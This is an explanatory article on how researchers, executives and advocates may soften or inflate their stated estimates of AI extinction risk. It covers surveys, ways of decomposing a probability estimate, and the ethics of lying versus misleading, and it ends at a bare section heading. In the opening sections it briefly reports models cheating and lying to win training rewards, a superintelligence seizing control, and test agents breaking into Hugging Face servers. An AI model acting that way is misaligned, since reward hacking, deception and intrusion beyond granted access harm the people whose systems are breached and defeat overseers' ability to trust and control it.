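# Softening Stated AI Risk Estimates for Policy and Media Audiences

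## What a stated AI risk estimate is, and how it gets softened

Softening an artificial intelligence (AI) risk estimate means deliberately describing the danger from AI as milder in public than one believes it is, in order to stay credible. Some people who work on AI think it could kill every human being. If they tell a legislator or journalist this, they risk sounding alarmist, and the listener may also ignore what they say about hacking or jobs. Saying something milder keeps the conversation going, but may leave the listener with a wrong idea of what they believe.

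The choice became a public controversy in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed him on X and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Prominent figures in the field had been giving similar odds for years, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications gaffe, or for fear marketing by a company weeks from selling shares to the public.

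### Why researchers disagree about extinction

Worry about AI risk starts with the industry's goal of building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about the danger, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that nobody knows how to build such a system safely. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe how one could become dangerous. Developers train models to get high scores, and the models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A far more capable system with the same habits might treat people as obstacles and take control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging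 Face, a hub for AI models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the attack followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt would. Sceptics don't see AI as a rival agent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the takeover risk overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what everyone reads. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures. They expect its large effects to take decades, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

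### The number and what it leaves out

People in the field express their worry as a p(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Speakers differ in which event and time span they mean. A complete estimate would have the form P(event by date, given conditions), but most of the numbers people quote lack at least one of these three parts.

Hubinger named an event (all humans dead) and a period (a decade). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 20% and the chance that it causes some sort of catastrophe at something like 70%. Christiano's "coin flip" refers to an AI takeover,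 in which AI systems run the world and humans cannot stop them, and it applies only if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower, though he still calls it exceptionally high. Prakash Narayanan, a technology optimist, debated the subject with Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He thinks there is a 5% chance that silicon hardware will have replaced all human bodies by 2050, yet his p(doom) for the same period is zero. He evidently does not count that outcome as doom, although most legislators would.

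Details of an estimate also get lost when people repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific though no data support it. She quotes his "within the next decade" correctly but changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later.

A private estimate is the probability a person would give a trusted colleague if nothing were at stake. A stated estimate is what the person says in public, whether a probability or words used in place of one. Outsiders normally see only the stated estimate, so they have to infer any gap between the two.

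People can express a milder view of AI risk in public than in private even if the risk can't be quantified. Someone who tells a friend "I think this will probably kill us" and tells a committee "there are some long-term concerns" has softened their view without using a percentage. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk completely unquantifiable and the percentages guesswork. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned about AI, partly agrees. In a BBC interview quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. These doubts are a good reason not to read a p(doom) as a measurement.

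### Five ways to soften

Suppose a researcher would tell a trusted colleague that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction by 2050. She could make that estimate sound milder in at least five ways.

1. Saying nothing. She sits through a two-hour hearing on the dangers of AI and never brings up extinction.
2. Giving a lower number. She tells a newspaper reporter that she would put the risk at "two or three per cent".
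3. Replacing the number with vague words. When a radio host asks her for odds, she answers that the risk is "not zero".
4. Putting a milder risk first. Her written testimony spends nine pages on fraud and fake videos and gives extinction half a sentence on the tenth.
5. Telling different audiences different things. She says 20% to a podcast for AI researchers on Monday and "a remote possibility" to a legislative committee on Thursday.

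If a speaker puts the risk at 20%, "not zero" is true, but it would also be true of one in a billion, and the listener can't tell which she means. She could instead give a lower number. Two or three per cent would be a false report of her view, but a speaker can give a lower number without saying anything untrue by quietly changing the event it refers to. For example, someone who shared both of Kokotajlo's estimates could answer "20%" to a question about catastrophe in general and not mention the 70%.

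Putting a milder risk first is a choice of frame, which is the aspect of an issue that a speaker leads with, such as extinction, national security, jobs or child safety. Every speaker has to lead with something. A witness who opens with child safety because she thinks it is the most urgent matter before the committee hasn't softened anything, but our researcher has if she chose the order so that nobody would notice the half-sentence on page ten.

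Telling different audiences different things usually combines the other methods, and it is the easiest for an opponent to expose, because podcasts and hearings are both recorded. Organisations sometimes try to prevent such contradictions through message discipline, which means agreeing on limits to what their people say and how they say it. A junior employee who calls the risk a "remote possibility" may then be following the organisation's rule more than her own judgement about credibility.

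### What resembles softening

Vague language often comes from real uncertainty. Christiano opened his lectures by saying that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He said he was wary of giving a number because no quantitative model exists and no set of past cases could show whether the probability is 10% or 50%. He can hardly have been protecting his listeners, since he went on to tell them that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Singal describes himself as "pretty worried" and says he has trouble being more precise. If he would say the same to a friend, "pretty worried" is his private estimate.

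When a speaker's estimate is very uncertain, a precise figure may mislead more than a loose phrase. Axios points out that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. So a speaker who drops the number may be hiding an alarming belief or removing false precision. Her wording is the same in both cases, and the difference is whether she would use it with a colleague.

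A low estimate can also be sincere. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. In *cutting ai safety down to size*, she writes that she acts on a lower p(doom), which she believes is more realistic, and that she puts 10–15% on nothing very bad happening at all. She asks whether this undermines her message, and says many people in AI safety seem to think that a pause is worth seeking only if catastrophe is guaranteed. She is unlikely to have chosen the number for effect, since her opponents can quote it against her.

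When someone really changes their mind, their private and stated estimates change together. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes such a change. He had long worried more about climate change than about AI. In a recorded conversation in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, he mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill people. By October 2026 he thought his old objections were ones that occur to anyone in the first few minutes and already have well-known answers. He now takes the danger more seriously and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. Likewise, a researcher who said 30% two years ago and says 5% today has not softened her estimate if she now believes 5%, though her listeners will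 want reasons, especially if she changed jobs in between.

People who keep to their assigned subject don't mislead anyone by leaving out their p(doom) if nobody has asked for it. For example, a committee might invite an electrical engineer only to explain how much power data centres use. But she would mislead the committee if a member asked her directly about the worst thing AI could do and she answered with power cuts while privately thinking of extinction.

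Silence is the hardest case to interpret. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures, regrets that Christiano has published little in recent years. Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. The duties of that job, caution, or a lack of time might explain his silence, but Wiblin does not say which.

### Estimates can also be inflated

People can also state a higher estimate than they privately hold. Harford observes that people make forecasts to grab attention or build a reputation as well as to inform decisions. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising his successful predictions. Someone who privately thinks the risk is 3% might say 30% because the higher number is more likely to get them interviewed.

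Companies are suspected of something more specific, which is talking about danger to advertise how powerful their products are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of this when it withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was too good at finding security flaws. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters against it. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and his complaint was about what one model could do, not the odds of extinction. Big Technology argues that such warnings would be a massive failure as advertising, because they invite hearings and pauses, which threaten revenue and share sales. It acknowledges that individual whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs. Such motives justify a closer look at a high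 estimate, but to show that it is inflated, a critic would need some sign that the speaker privately believes a lower one.

### Who faces the choice, and what they can lose

AI lab staff can lose their jobs, and with them their influence over how the company builds its systems. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". One of the three, Mikita Balesni, believes they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts, and neither involves anyone's p(doom). The effect on colleagues may be the same whichever account is right. The three fear that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissal has already discouraged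 open disagreement inside the company.

Executives can speak more freely and have more money at stake. Anthropic's share sale could value the company at $2 trillion, according to Axios. An executive who tells investors that the product may cause human extinction also gives regulators a reason to stop it, and has to explain why he is building it.

Academics depend less on the companies, but they risk their standing. Singal describes how critics dismiss worried people as odd, pointing to the unconventional lifestyles in some of the Californian circles where the concern first spread. A professor may not want to be associated with those people in print. Gowers reports that he had put off thinking about the subject at all, because he feared that a high estimate would give him moral duties he would rather avoid.

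Policy advocates depend on access to policymakers and their staff. A legislative aide who decides that an advocate is a crank will not book a second meeting, and opponents already use the label "doomer". This mostly hostile word refers to someone who warns that AI may cause extinction, but people often stretch it to cover anyone who favours regulating AI. The blogger Zvi, who is worried about AI himself, says in *AI #189* that opponents now answer insiders' warnings chiefly with personal attacks on anyone connected to AI safety. Their main target is effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by evidence and calculation, whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. But an advocate who sounds too calm gives the aide no reason to treat the matter as urgent.

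Officials answer to politicians. TVW reports that President Trump has stressed beating China in AI and has signed orders to limit regulation by the states. A US official who announced a one-in-five chance of extinction would contradict the administration's priorities, and would probably lose influence and possibly the post.

All of these people face two questions when deciding whether to soften an estimate. The first is whether softening works, meaning that a legislator who hears the milder version listens longer and does more about the danger than one who hears the private estimate. The second is whether softening is honest. A softened estimate might help pass a good law and still deceive the people who voted for it. If the estimate is blunt and entirely truthful, the legislator might end the meeting.

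## Working out the full estimate before deciding what to say

A speaker can't tell whether she is softening her estimate until she knows what it is. Working it out takes some arithmetic, because "the chance that AI kills everyone" can mean several things, and an honest person will have a different number for each.

### One person's numbers

Suppose a researcher called Marta thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040, a 30% chance that people lose control of it if it is built, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they lose control. She calculates her other estimates by multiplying these probabilities, leaving out any step that the question takes for granted. For questions about the next ten years, she also guesses that the chance of superintelligence in that time is 40%.

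| Question to Marta | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will people lose control of superintelligence by 2040? | 60% × 30% | 18% |
| If someone builds superintelligence, will it kill everyone? | 30% × 50% | 15% |
| Will AI kill everyone by 2040? | 60% × 30% × 50% | 9% |
| Will AI kill everyone within ten years? | 40% × 30% × 50% | 6% |

All four answers are true reports of what Marta thinks, and the highest is three times the lowest. The gap between 18% and 9% comes from cases in which people lose control but survive, perhaps as something like pets, and she has to decide whether those cases count as doom.

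The sums also rest on assumptions that are easy to miss. The 9% is right only if disaster follows soon after superintelligence is built, but a system built in 2039 might not cause one until 2045. The ten-year figure uses the same 30% for losing control, but an earlier arrival would leave less time for safety research, so Marta may want a higher number there. She has also left out any way for AI to kill everyone without superintelligence, for example by helping someone design a virus.

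Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, estimated the risk in much this way in July 2023. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and better than even odds that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. He put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%. Multiplying his two inputs gives at least 25%, so he presumably allowed for something else or rounded down.

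Christiano had already published a list of his own estimates that April. He gave about a 20% chance of an AI takeover and about a 50% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. A newspaper headline six days later included only the 50% figure, describing it as the chance that AI ends in "doom".

### Adding other people's views

Marta reached 9% by her own reasoning, so it is her independent impression. She also knows that colleagues whose judgement she respects say 5%. If she has no reason to think she is better at this than they are, she might average the two and settle on 7%. That is her all-things-considered estimate, the one she should use if she has to act.

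Geoffrey Hinton has given both his own estimate of existential risk and one that accounts for other people's opinions. In June 2024 he told METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less," he said. He thought 10 to 20% was plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

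Hinton gave the lower figure because other informed people disagreed with him, which is different from lowering it to seem respectable. He also gave both figures on camera. But he said he "actually" thought the higher one, and a listener who hears only "10 to 20%" would not know that. The 10% he later accepted in his BBC interview looks like the bottom of this range, but he may not have become less worried, because the two estimates cover different outcomes. In 2024 he was talking about an existential threat with no deadline, while International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in 2026 he was talking about everyone dying within ten years.

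Averaging can also introduce errors. Marta's 7% gives her as much weight as all of her colleagues together. If there are ten of them and each counts as much as she does, the average is about 5.4%. Her 9% and their 5% must also be estimates of the same thing. If theirs was for extinction this century and hers was for something else, the average is meaningless. Passing on adjusted figures can also lead people to count the same opinion twice. Suppose Marta tells one of these colleagues 7%, and he averages it with his own 5% to get 6%. Her 7% already included his view. He should have asked for her 9%, which would have given him an average of 7%.

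### What AI researchers answer

For the views of the wider field, people usually turn to AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. The project got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

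The general version of the main question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. AI Impacts also gave some respondents, chosen at random, one of two variants of the question. Across all three versions, with 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%. Just over half of the researchers (51%) said at least 10%, and 26% said at least 25%. At the other end, a quarter said 1% or less, according to the quartiles in Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

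A speaker could truthfully say that researchers put the risk at 18% on average, or that the typical researcher puts it at 10%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% a year later. "Doubled in a year" would make a good headline, but the median only just reached 10%, since only 51% of researchers answered 10% or higher.

Marta should compare these results with her 18%, not her 9%, because the question covers disempowerment as well as death. The comparison is still inexact, since the general question had no deadline and her estimate only runs to 2040.

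AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction, though some evidence suggests it was a small part. People who quote the survey often drop the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, reports the 2023 result as a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years".

Small changes in wording also produced different answers. In 2023 the general question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean to 14.4%, as expected. A third version, which asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", had a median of 10%. That median should be no higher than the general question's, because the third version leaves out cases where AI ruins humanity while some people remain in full control of it. Each respondent saw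 only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the third wording probably brought a particular danger to mind and made it seem more likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2023 round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

Wording matters even more for dates. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap between two questions that sound nearly the same. If Marta borrowed her first step from this survey, her 60% by 2040 would look a little bold compared with the 2042 date, but absurd compared with 2098.

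The survey had a 10% response rate, and worried researchers might have been more willing to reply. AI Impacts answers this concern fairly well. Its invitation does not mention risk, and in 2023 the respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Portfolio points out that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. All the answers date from well before the break-in at Hugging Face.

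Self-selected groups give much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from a Harvard audience that answered a modified version of the question before the event began. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. So Marta's all-things-considered estimate depends heavily on whom she counts as a peer. If she ignores the different time spans and averages her 18% with that group's 25%, she gets 21.5%. If she uses the AI Impacts median of 10% instead, she gets 14%.

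### What forecasting panels answer

Forecasters disagree at least as much as researchers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results were published in 2023, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Apart from seven answers of exactly zero, their estimates ranged from below one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. The question covered only literal extinction, so one would expect lower figures than AI Impacts got, but that difference can't explain such a wide range.

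The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late spring 2026 it asked them about another event, an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

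### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think nobody should state these probabilities at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be one that people can prove or disprove. Marta's 9% does badly on this test. Everyone being alive in 2041 wouldn't disprove it, because she thought survival was likely, and nobody would be left to evaluate it if everyone had died.

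Parts of her estimate can be checked, such as whether superintelligence arrives by 2040, and shorter-term forecasts can show who has good judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians between three and four hours, and they will soon know how close they were. But this only tests the first step of Marta's estimate. No past cases bear on whether an AI that has escaped human control would kill everyone, so her 50% for that step is little more than a guess.

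People may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates came out almost a million times lower. If this holds generally, a "5%" in a survey could be close to worthless. AI Impacts replies that this result has appeared only once, and that it's hard to see why someone who means one in a million would type 5 rather than 0 or 1 when asked for a percentage. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who were already worried are more likely to have thought about it.

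Richard Hanania, a political commentator, draws a different lesson from the AI Impacts quartiles. He thinks outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but here the experts can't agree on anything. One of his readers answers that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies, because in both cases governments should try to make the risk hundreds of times smaller. If so, much of the disagreement doesn't matter to a legislator. It would matter if the true figure were one in a million, and a quarter of the researchers surveyed said 1% or less.

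The main argument for giving a number anyway is that governments can't avoid guessing. AI Impacts points out that when a government chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it, it is betting on how large the harms and benefits will be. If a witness tells a committee that the risk is unknowable, its members still have to vote. Many will take "unknowable" to mean "nothing to plan for" and in effect put the risk near zero. If the witness privately thinks the risk is 20%, she has let them adopt a figure she disagrees with.

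This doesn't require anyone to give a percentage. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that in September 2026 Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which is clearly not reassuring. In 2023 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, gave a range of 10–90%. That range is wide, but it rules out both "don't worry" and "we're certainly doomed" without overstating his precision. Researchers can also say what they think governments should do. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

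The critics are right that nobody can defend choosing 9% over 7%. Working out the full estimate will still make it easier for Marta to defend the broader claim that the risk is far above one in a million and well below even odds.

### What to write down before speaking

Marta should write four things next to her number, starting with the event it refers to. Even professional forecasters can misstate it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after a reader objected.

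She should write the period as a calendar date. Shendruk's mistake about Hubinger's decade is easy to make, and the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also uses "this decade".

The condition is what Marta takes for granted in her estimate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives at least 10% for Neel Nanda and about 50% for Geoffrey Irving without specifying whether either figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence. For a legislator, the most important condition is what governments do. Another of Hanania's readers suspects that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If Marta's 9% includes that expectation, an opponent of regulation could quote it to argue that regulation is unnecessary, so she needs a second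 figure for the risk if governments do nothing.

Lastly, she should note whose views the number includes. Her note might read, "I think there is a 9% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2040 if governments carry on roughly as they are now. That reflects only my own reasoning. After allowing for colleagues who say 5%, my estimate is 7%."

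## When softening an estimate is dishonest

A speaker who has written down her estimate can tell when a public statement falls short of it, but she still has to decide which shortfalls are honest. Suppose a researcher named Ruth privately estimates a 20% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050. Almost everyone who has argued about this agrees that she shouldn't tell a reporter 2%. They disagree about whether she may use vague words that leave a wrong impression, and whether she may say nothing.

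### Lying, misleading and leaving things out

On the usual philosophical definition, a person lies when she tells someone something she believes is false, intending them to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes this as the most widely accepted definition, though philosophers have attacked every part of it. A statement can therefore be a lie even if it is true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there and the guards arrest the comrade. The prisoner still lied, and Ruth would also be lying if she said 2%, even if 2% were the better estimate.

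People also convey things they don't state, which the philosopher H. P. Grice called implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Alan understands that she isn't going, because he assumes she is trying to answer him. Grice thought listeners generally expect speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the conversation requires. If Barb does have to work but plans to go to the party afterwards, she has misled Alan without lying.

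Someone who says "some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, since she would otherwise have said "all". A witness who says there is "some risk" of extinction similarly suggests that the risk is not large. Another of Grice's examples is a reference for a philosophy job that praises the candidate's English and attendance and says nothing else. Any reader will conclude that he is bad at philosophy. Readers of written testimony with nine pages on fraud and half a sentence on extinction will likewise conclude that the witness doesn't take extinction very seriously.

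Critics of Grice point out that the same words can convey different things. "Some athletes smoke" can also mean "I don't know whether all of them do", and "some risk" can mean "I don't know how much". Someone who softens an estimate can use this ambiguity to deny it later. But speakers can cancel an implicature by adding to what they said, as in "some athletes smoke, in fact all of them do". Ruth can check a phrase by adding her private estimate to it. If the number sounds like a correction, the phrase would have misled people without it.

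Leaving something out is harder to classify. On the usual definition, nobody can lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement. Silence counts as a statement only when everyone knows what it stands for. In a 1987 California case, prospective juror Eric Luis Meza stayed silent and kept his hand down when questioned. The court took his silence as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury. Some writers go further and call any withholding of information a lie if the person intends to deceive. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* classifies deliberately withholding information as deception, but not lying, when it leads the other person to a false conclusion. By that standard, Ruth's silence about extinction could be deceptive in some conversations but not in others.

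### Whether misleading is better than lying

People who soften their estimates often take comfort in having said nothing false. PhilPapers' *Lying vs Misleading* retells the classic story in their favour. Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when his pursuers, who didn't recognise him, asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed past them.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul thinks this comfort is mistaken. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), she argues that misleading someone is no better than lying, other things being equal, so a person who feels a need to deceive might as well lie. Webber (2023) summarises her reasoning as being that the two can have the same intention and outcome, and nearly the same means.

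Jonathan Webber disagrees with her because he thinks getting caught lying damages trust more than getting caught misleading. If you catch someone misleading you, you can still ask a direct question and trust the answer, but after you catch someone lying, you can't trust their answers or their hints. *Liar!* (Webber, 2013) discusses a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times in two minutes. Howard never answered it. Viewers could see that he was dodging, but also that he would rather look evasive than lie, and Webber thinks this may have made his direct statements more believable.

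Sam Berstler gives a different reason for thinking that lying is worse than misleading. In *What's the Good of Language?*, she argues that language works only because people generally say what they believe. Liars benefit from this practice without doing their share to maintain it, which is unfair to everyone else. In her main example, Judith tries her brother's disgusting cake and tells him it is the best dessert she has had all week. This is true, because the only other dessert she had was burnt. Judith has misled her brother, but she hasn't broken the practice. Berstler claims only that there is always one extra reason not to lie, and she accepts that misleading people can be seriously wrong. In another of her examples, a professor finds a devastating error in the paper of a student he hates. He tells the student only that the paper raises important questions, hoping that the student will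 present it and embarrass himself.

In *Better Lie*, Rees argues the opposite, that lying is generally better than misleading. Believing a lie only requires accepting what the speaker said, but a misled listener has also worked out what the speaker must have meant. That takes more trust, which the speaker has exploited.

Webber's argument is the most useful one for public statements, but it depends on the listener being able to ask a follow-up question. Howard's interviewer was willing to ask the same thing twelve times. A radio audience can't ask Ruth anything, and a legislator with five minutes for four witnesses probably won't. If nobody asks, her misleading phrase leaves listeners with the same false belief as a lie would. The stakes also matter more than whether the speaker lies or misleads. Webber says that careless medical advice is worse than a lie that keeps a party secret, and misleading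 a legislature about human extinction is surely worse than lying about something trivial.

### The accusation against AI safety advocates

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), accused much of the AI safety community of lying to the public. Both were campaigning to stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. They said that too many of the researchers, investors and politicians with whom they had discussed a halt thought it would be best but wasn't feasible, and so would argue for something feasible instead. These people believed that nobody would listen to the feasible proposal if they admitted what they really thought, so they would be tactical in what they said while avoiding outright lies.

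Leahy and Alfour replied that "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention. They claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped, and that carrying on had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. In public, the same people were much louder in their support for responsible scaling policies, which are company commitments to add safeguards or pause as models become more capable. Dario Amodei had used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme position. Other people then told Leahy and Alfour that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. Leahy and Alfour therefore thought that people who hid their beliefs had made things harder for those who spoke openly. They called this lying for personal gain, because it won influence for the people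 who did it.

Alfour later defined a lie more broadly, as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. Under this definition, an omission or a change of subject can be a lie, and people can lie by accident. He accepts some lies, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is or lying to protect your private life. He is much stricter about extinction, because he thinks people can't act together against a danger if they don't know who else sees it.

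Leahy and Alfour say people should be honest even if they expect honesty to increase the chance of disaster. They also predicted that honesty would work better than tactics, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar case for bluntness.

### Replies to the accusation

Some of the accused said they had never hidden anything. Leahy and Alfour had singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence". He replied that he generally tried to answer honestly and often said the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly. Another commenter gave a p(doom) of about 35% but thought that good scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%. A person with those numbers can sincerely prefer regulation to a general halt. Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations that outsiders can't check, so their readers couldn't tell how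 many people really held the belief in question.

Other critics rejected the definition. In a comment under *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Eli Tyre described policy staff who campaign on the danger of AI-designed bioweapons. They believe this danger is real, but they worry more about an AI takeover and don't mention it. Tyre doesn't call this lying, because they haven't made anything up and people in politics normally leave out much of what they think. He thinks it becomes a lie when someone asks them directly about a takeover and their answer implies a lower risk than they believe. He still worries that if almost everyone who could warn a government holds back, it may not take the danger seriously until too late, even though none of them has lied.

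Readers also objected that people don't have to tell every listener everything they believe. One challenged Alfour to list his five most controversial political opinions, arguing that his rule made omitting them a lie. Another said contracts barred him from revealing things he knew from work. These are good reasons to reject a duty to say everything, but Leahy and Alfour's original rule was narrower. It covers hiding a belief only when that predictably leaves people with false beliefs, and readers don't infer Alfour's political opinions from what he writes about AI.

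The best defence of selective argument is that some institutions depend on people taking sides. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to volunteer evidence against her client. Likewise, someone promoting a bill to require safety audits can argue only for audits, and if her stated reasons are good enough, legislators can vote for the bill without knowing her p(doom). This works as long as listeners know her role. A lawyer's role is obvious, but a professor who testifies as an independent expert appears to be giving her whole assessment. Even an open advocate has to describe her reasons carefully. If Ruth's main reason for supporting the bill is the risk of extinction, she can truthfully say "one reason to pass this bill is hacking", but "I support this bill because of hacking" is misleading.

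Leahy and Alfour were also asking for two different admissions, one about the size of the risk and one about the need to stop. One commenter thought researchers should be open about catastrophic risk but needn't endorse a halt. He compared this to climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying the danger was real, but pressing them to support shrinking the economy had hurt the cause. A researcher who puts the risk at 20% and opposes a halt isn't hiding support for one, and she can still give her estimate.

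The commenters also argued about a real case from a US Senate hearing, where Senator Peters asked how much risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Two witnesses said they didn't think apocalyptic risks needed attention. The third, Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, said "I don't know", called it a difficult question, and moved on to tests, audits and controls on computing power. One commenter thought this answer misrepresented what Matheny believed. Another thought he was answering a question about timing, and a third thought he had hidden his view without misleading anyone.

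Nobody in the discussion could show what Matheny privately believed, so the accusation is unproven. But "I don't know" can easily sound like mild agreement when two colleagues have just dismissed a danger. Matheny could have avoided this problem by giving the answer Tyre suggested, that he didn't know how likely a catastrophe was and that he found the concern credible.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

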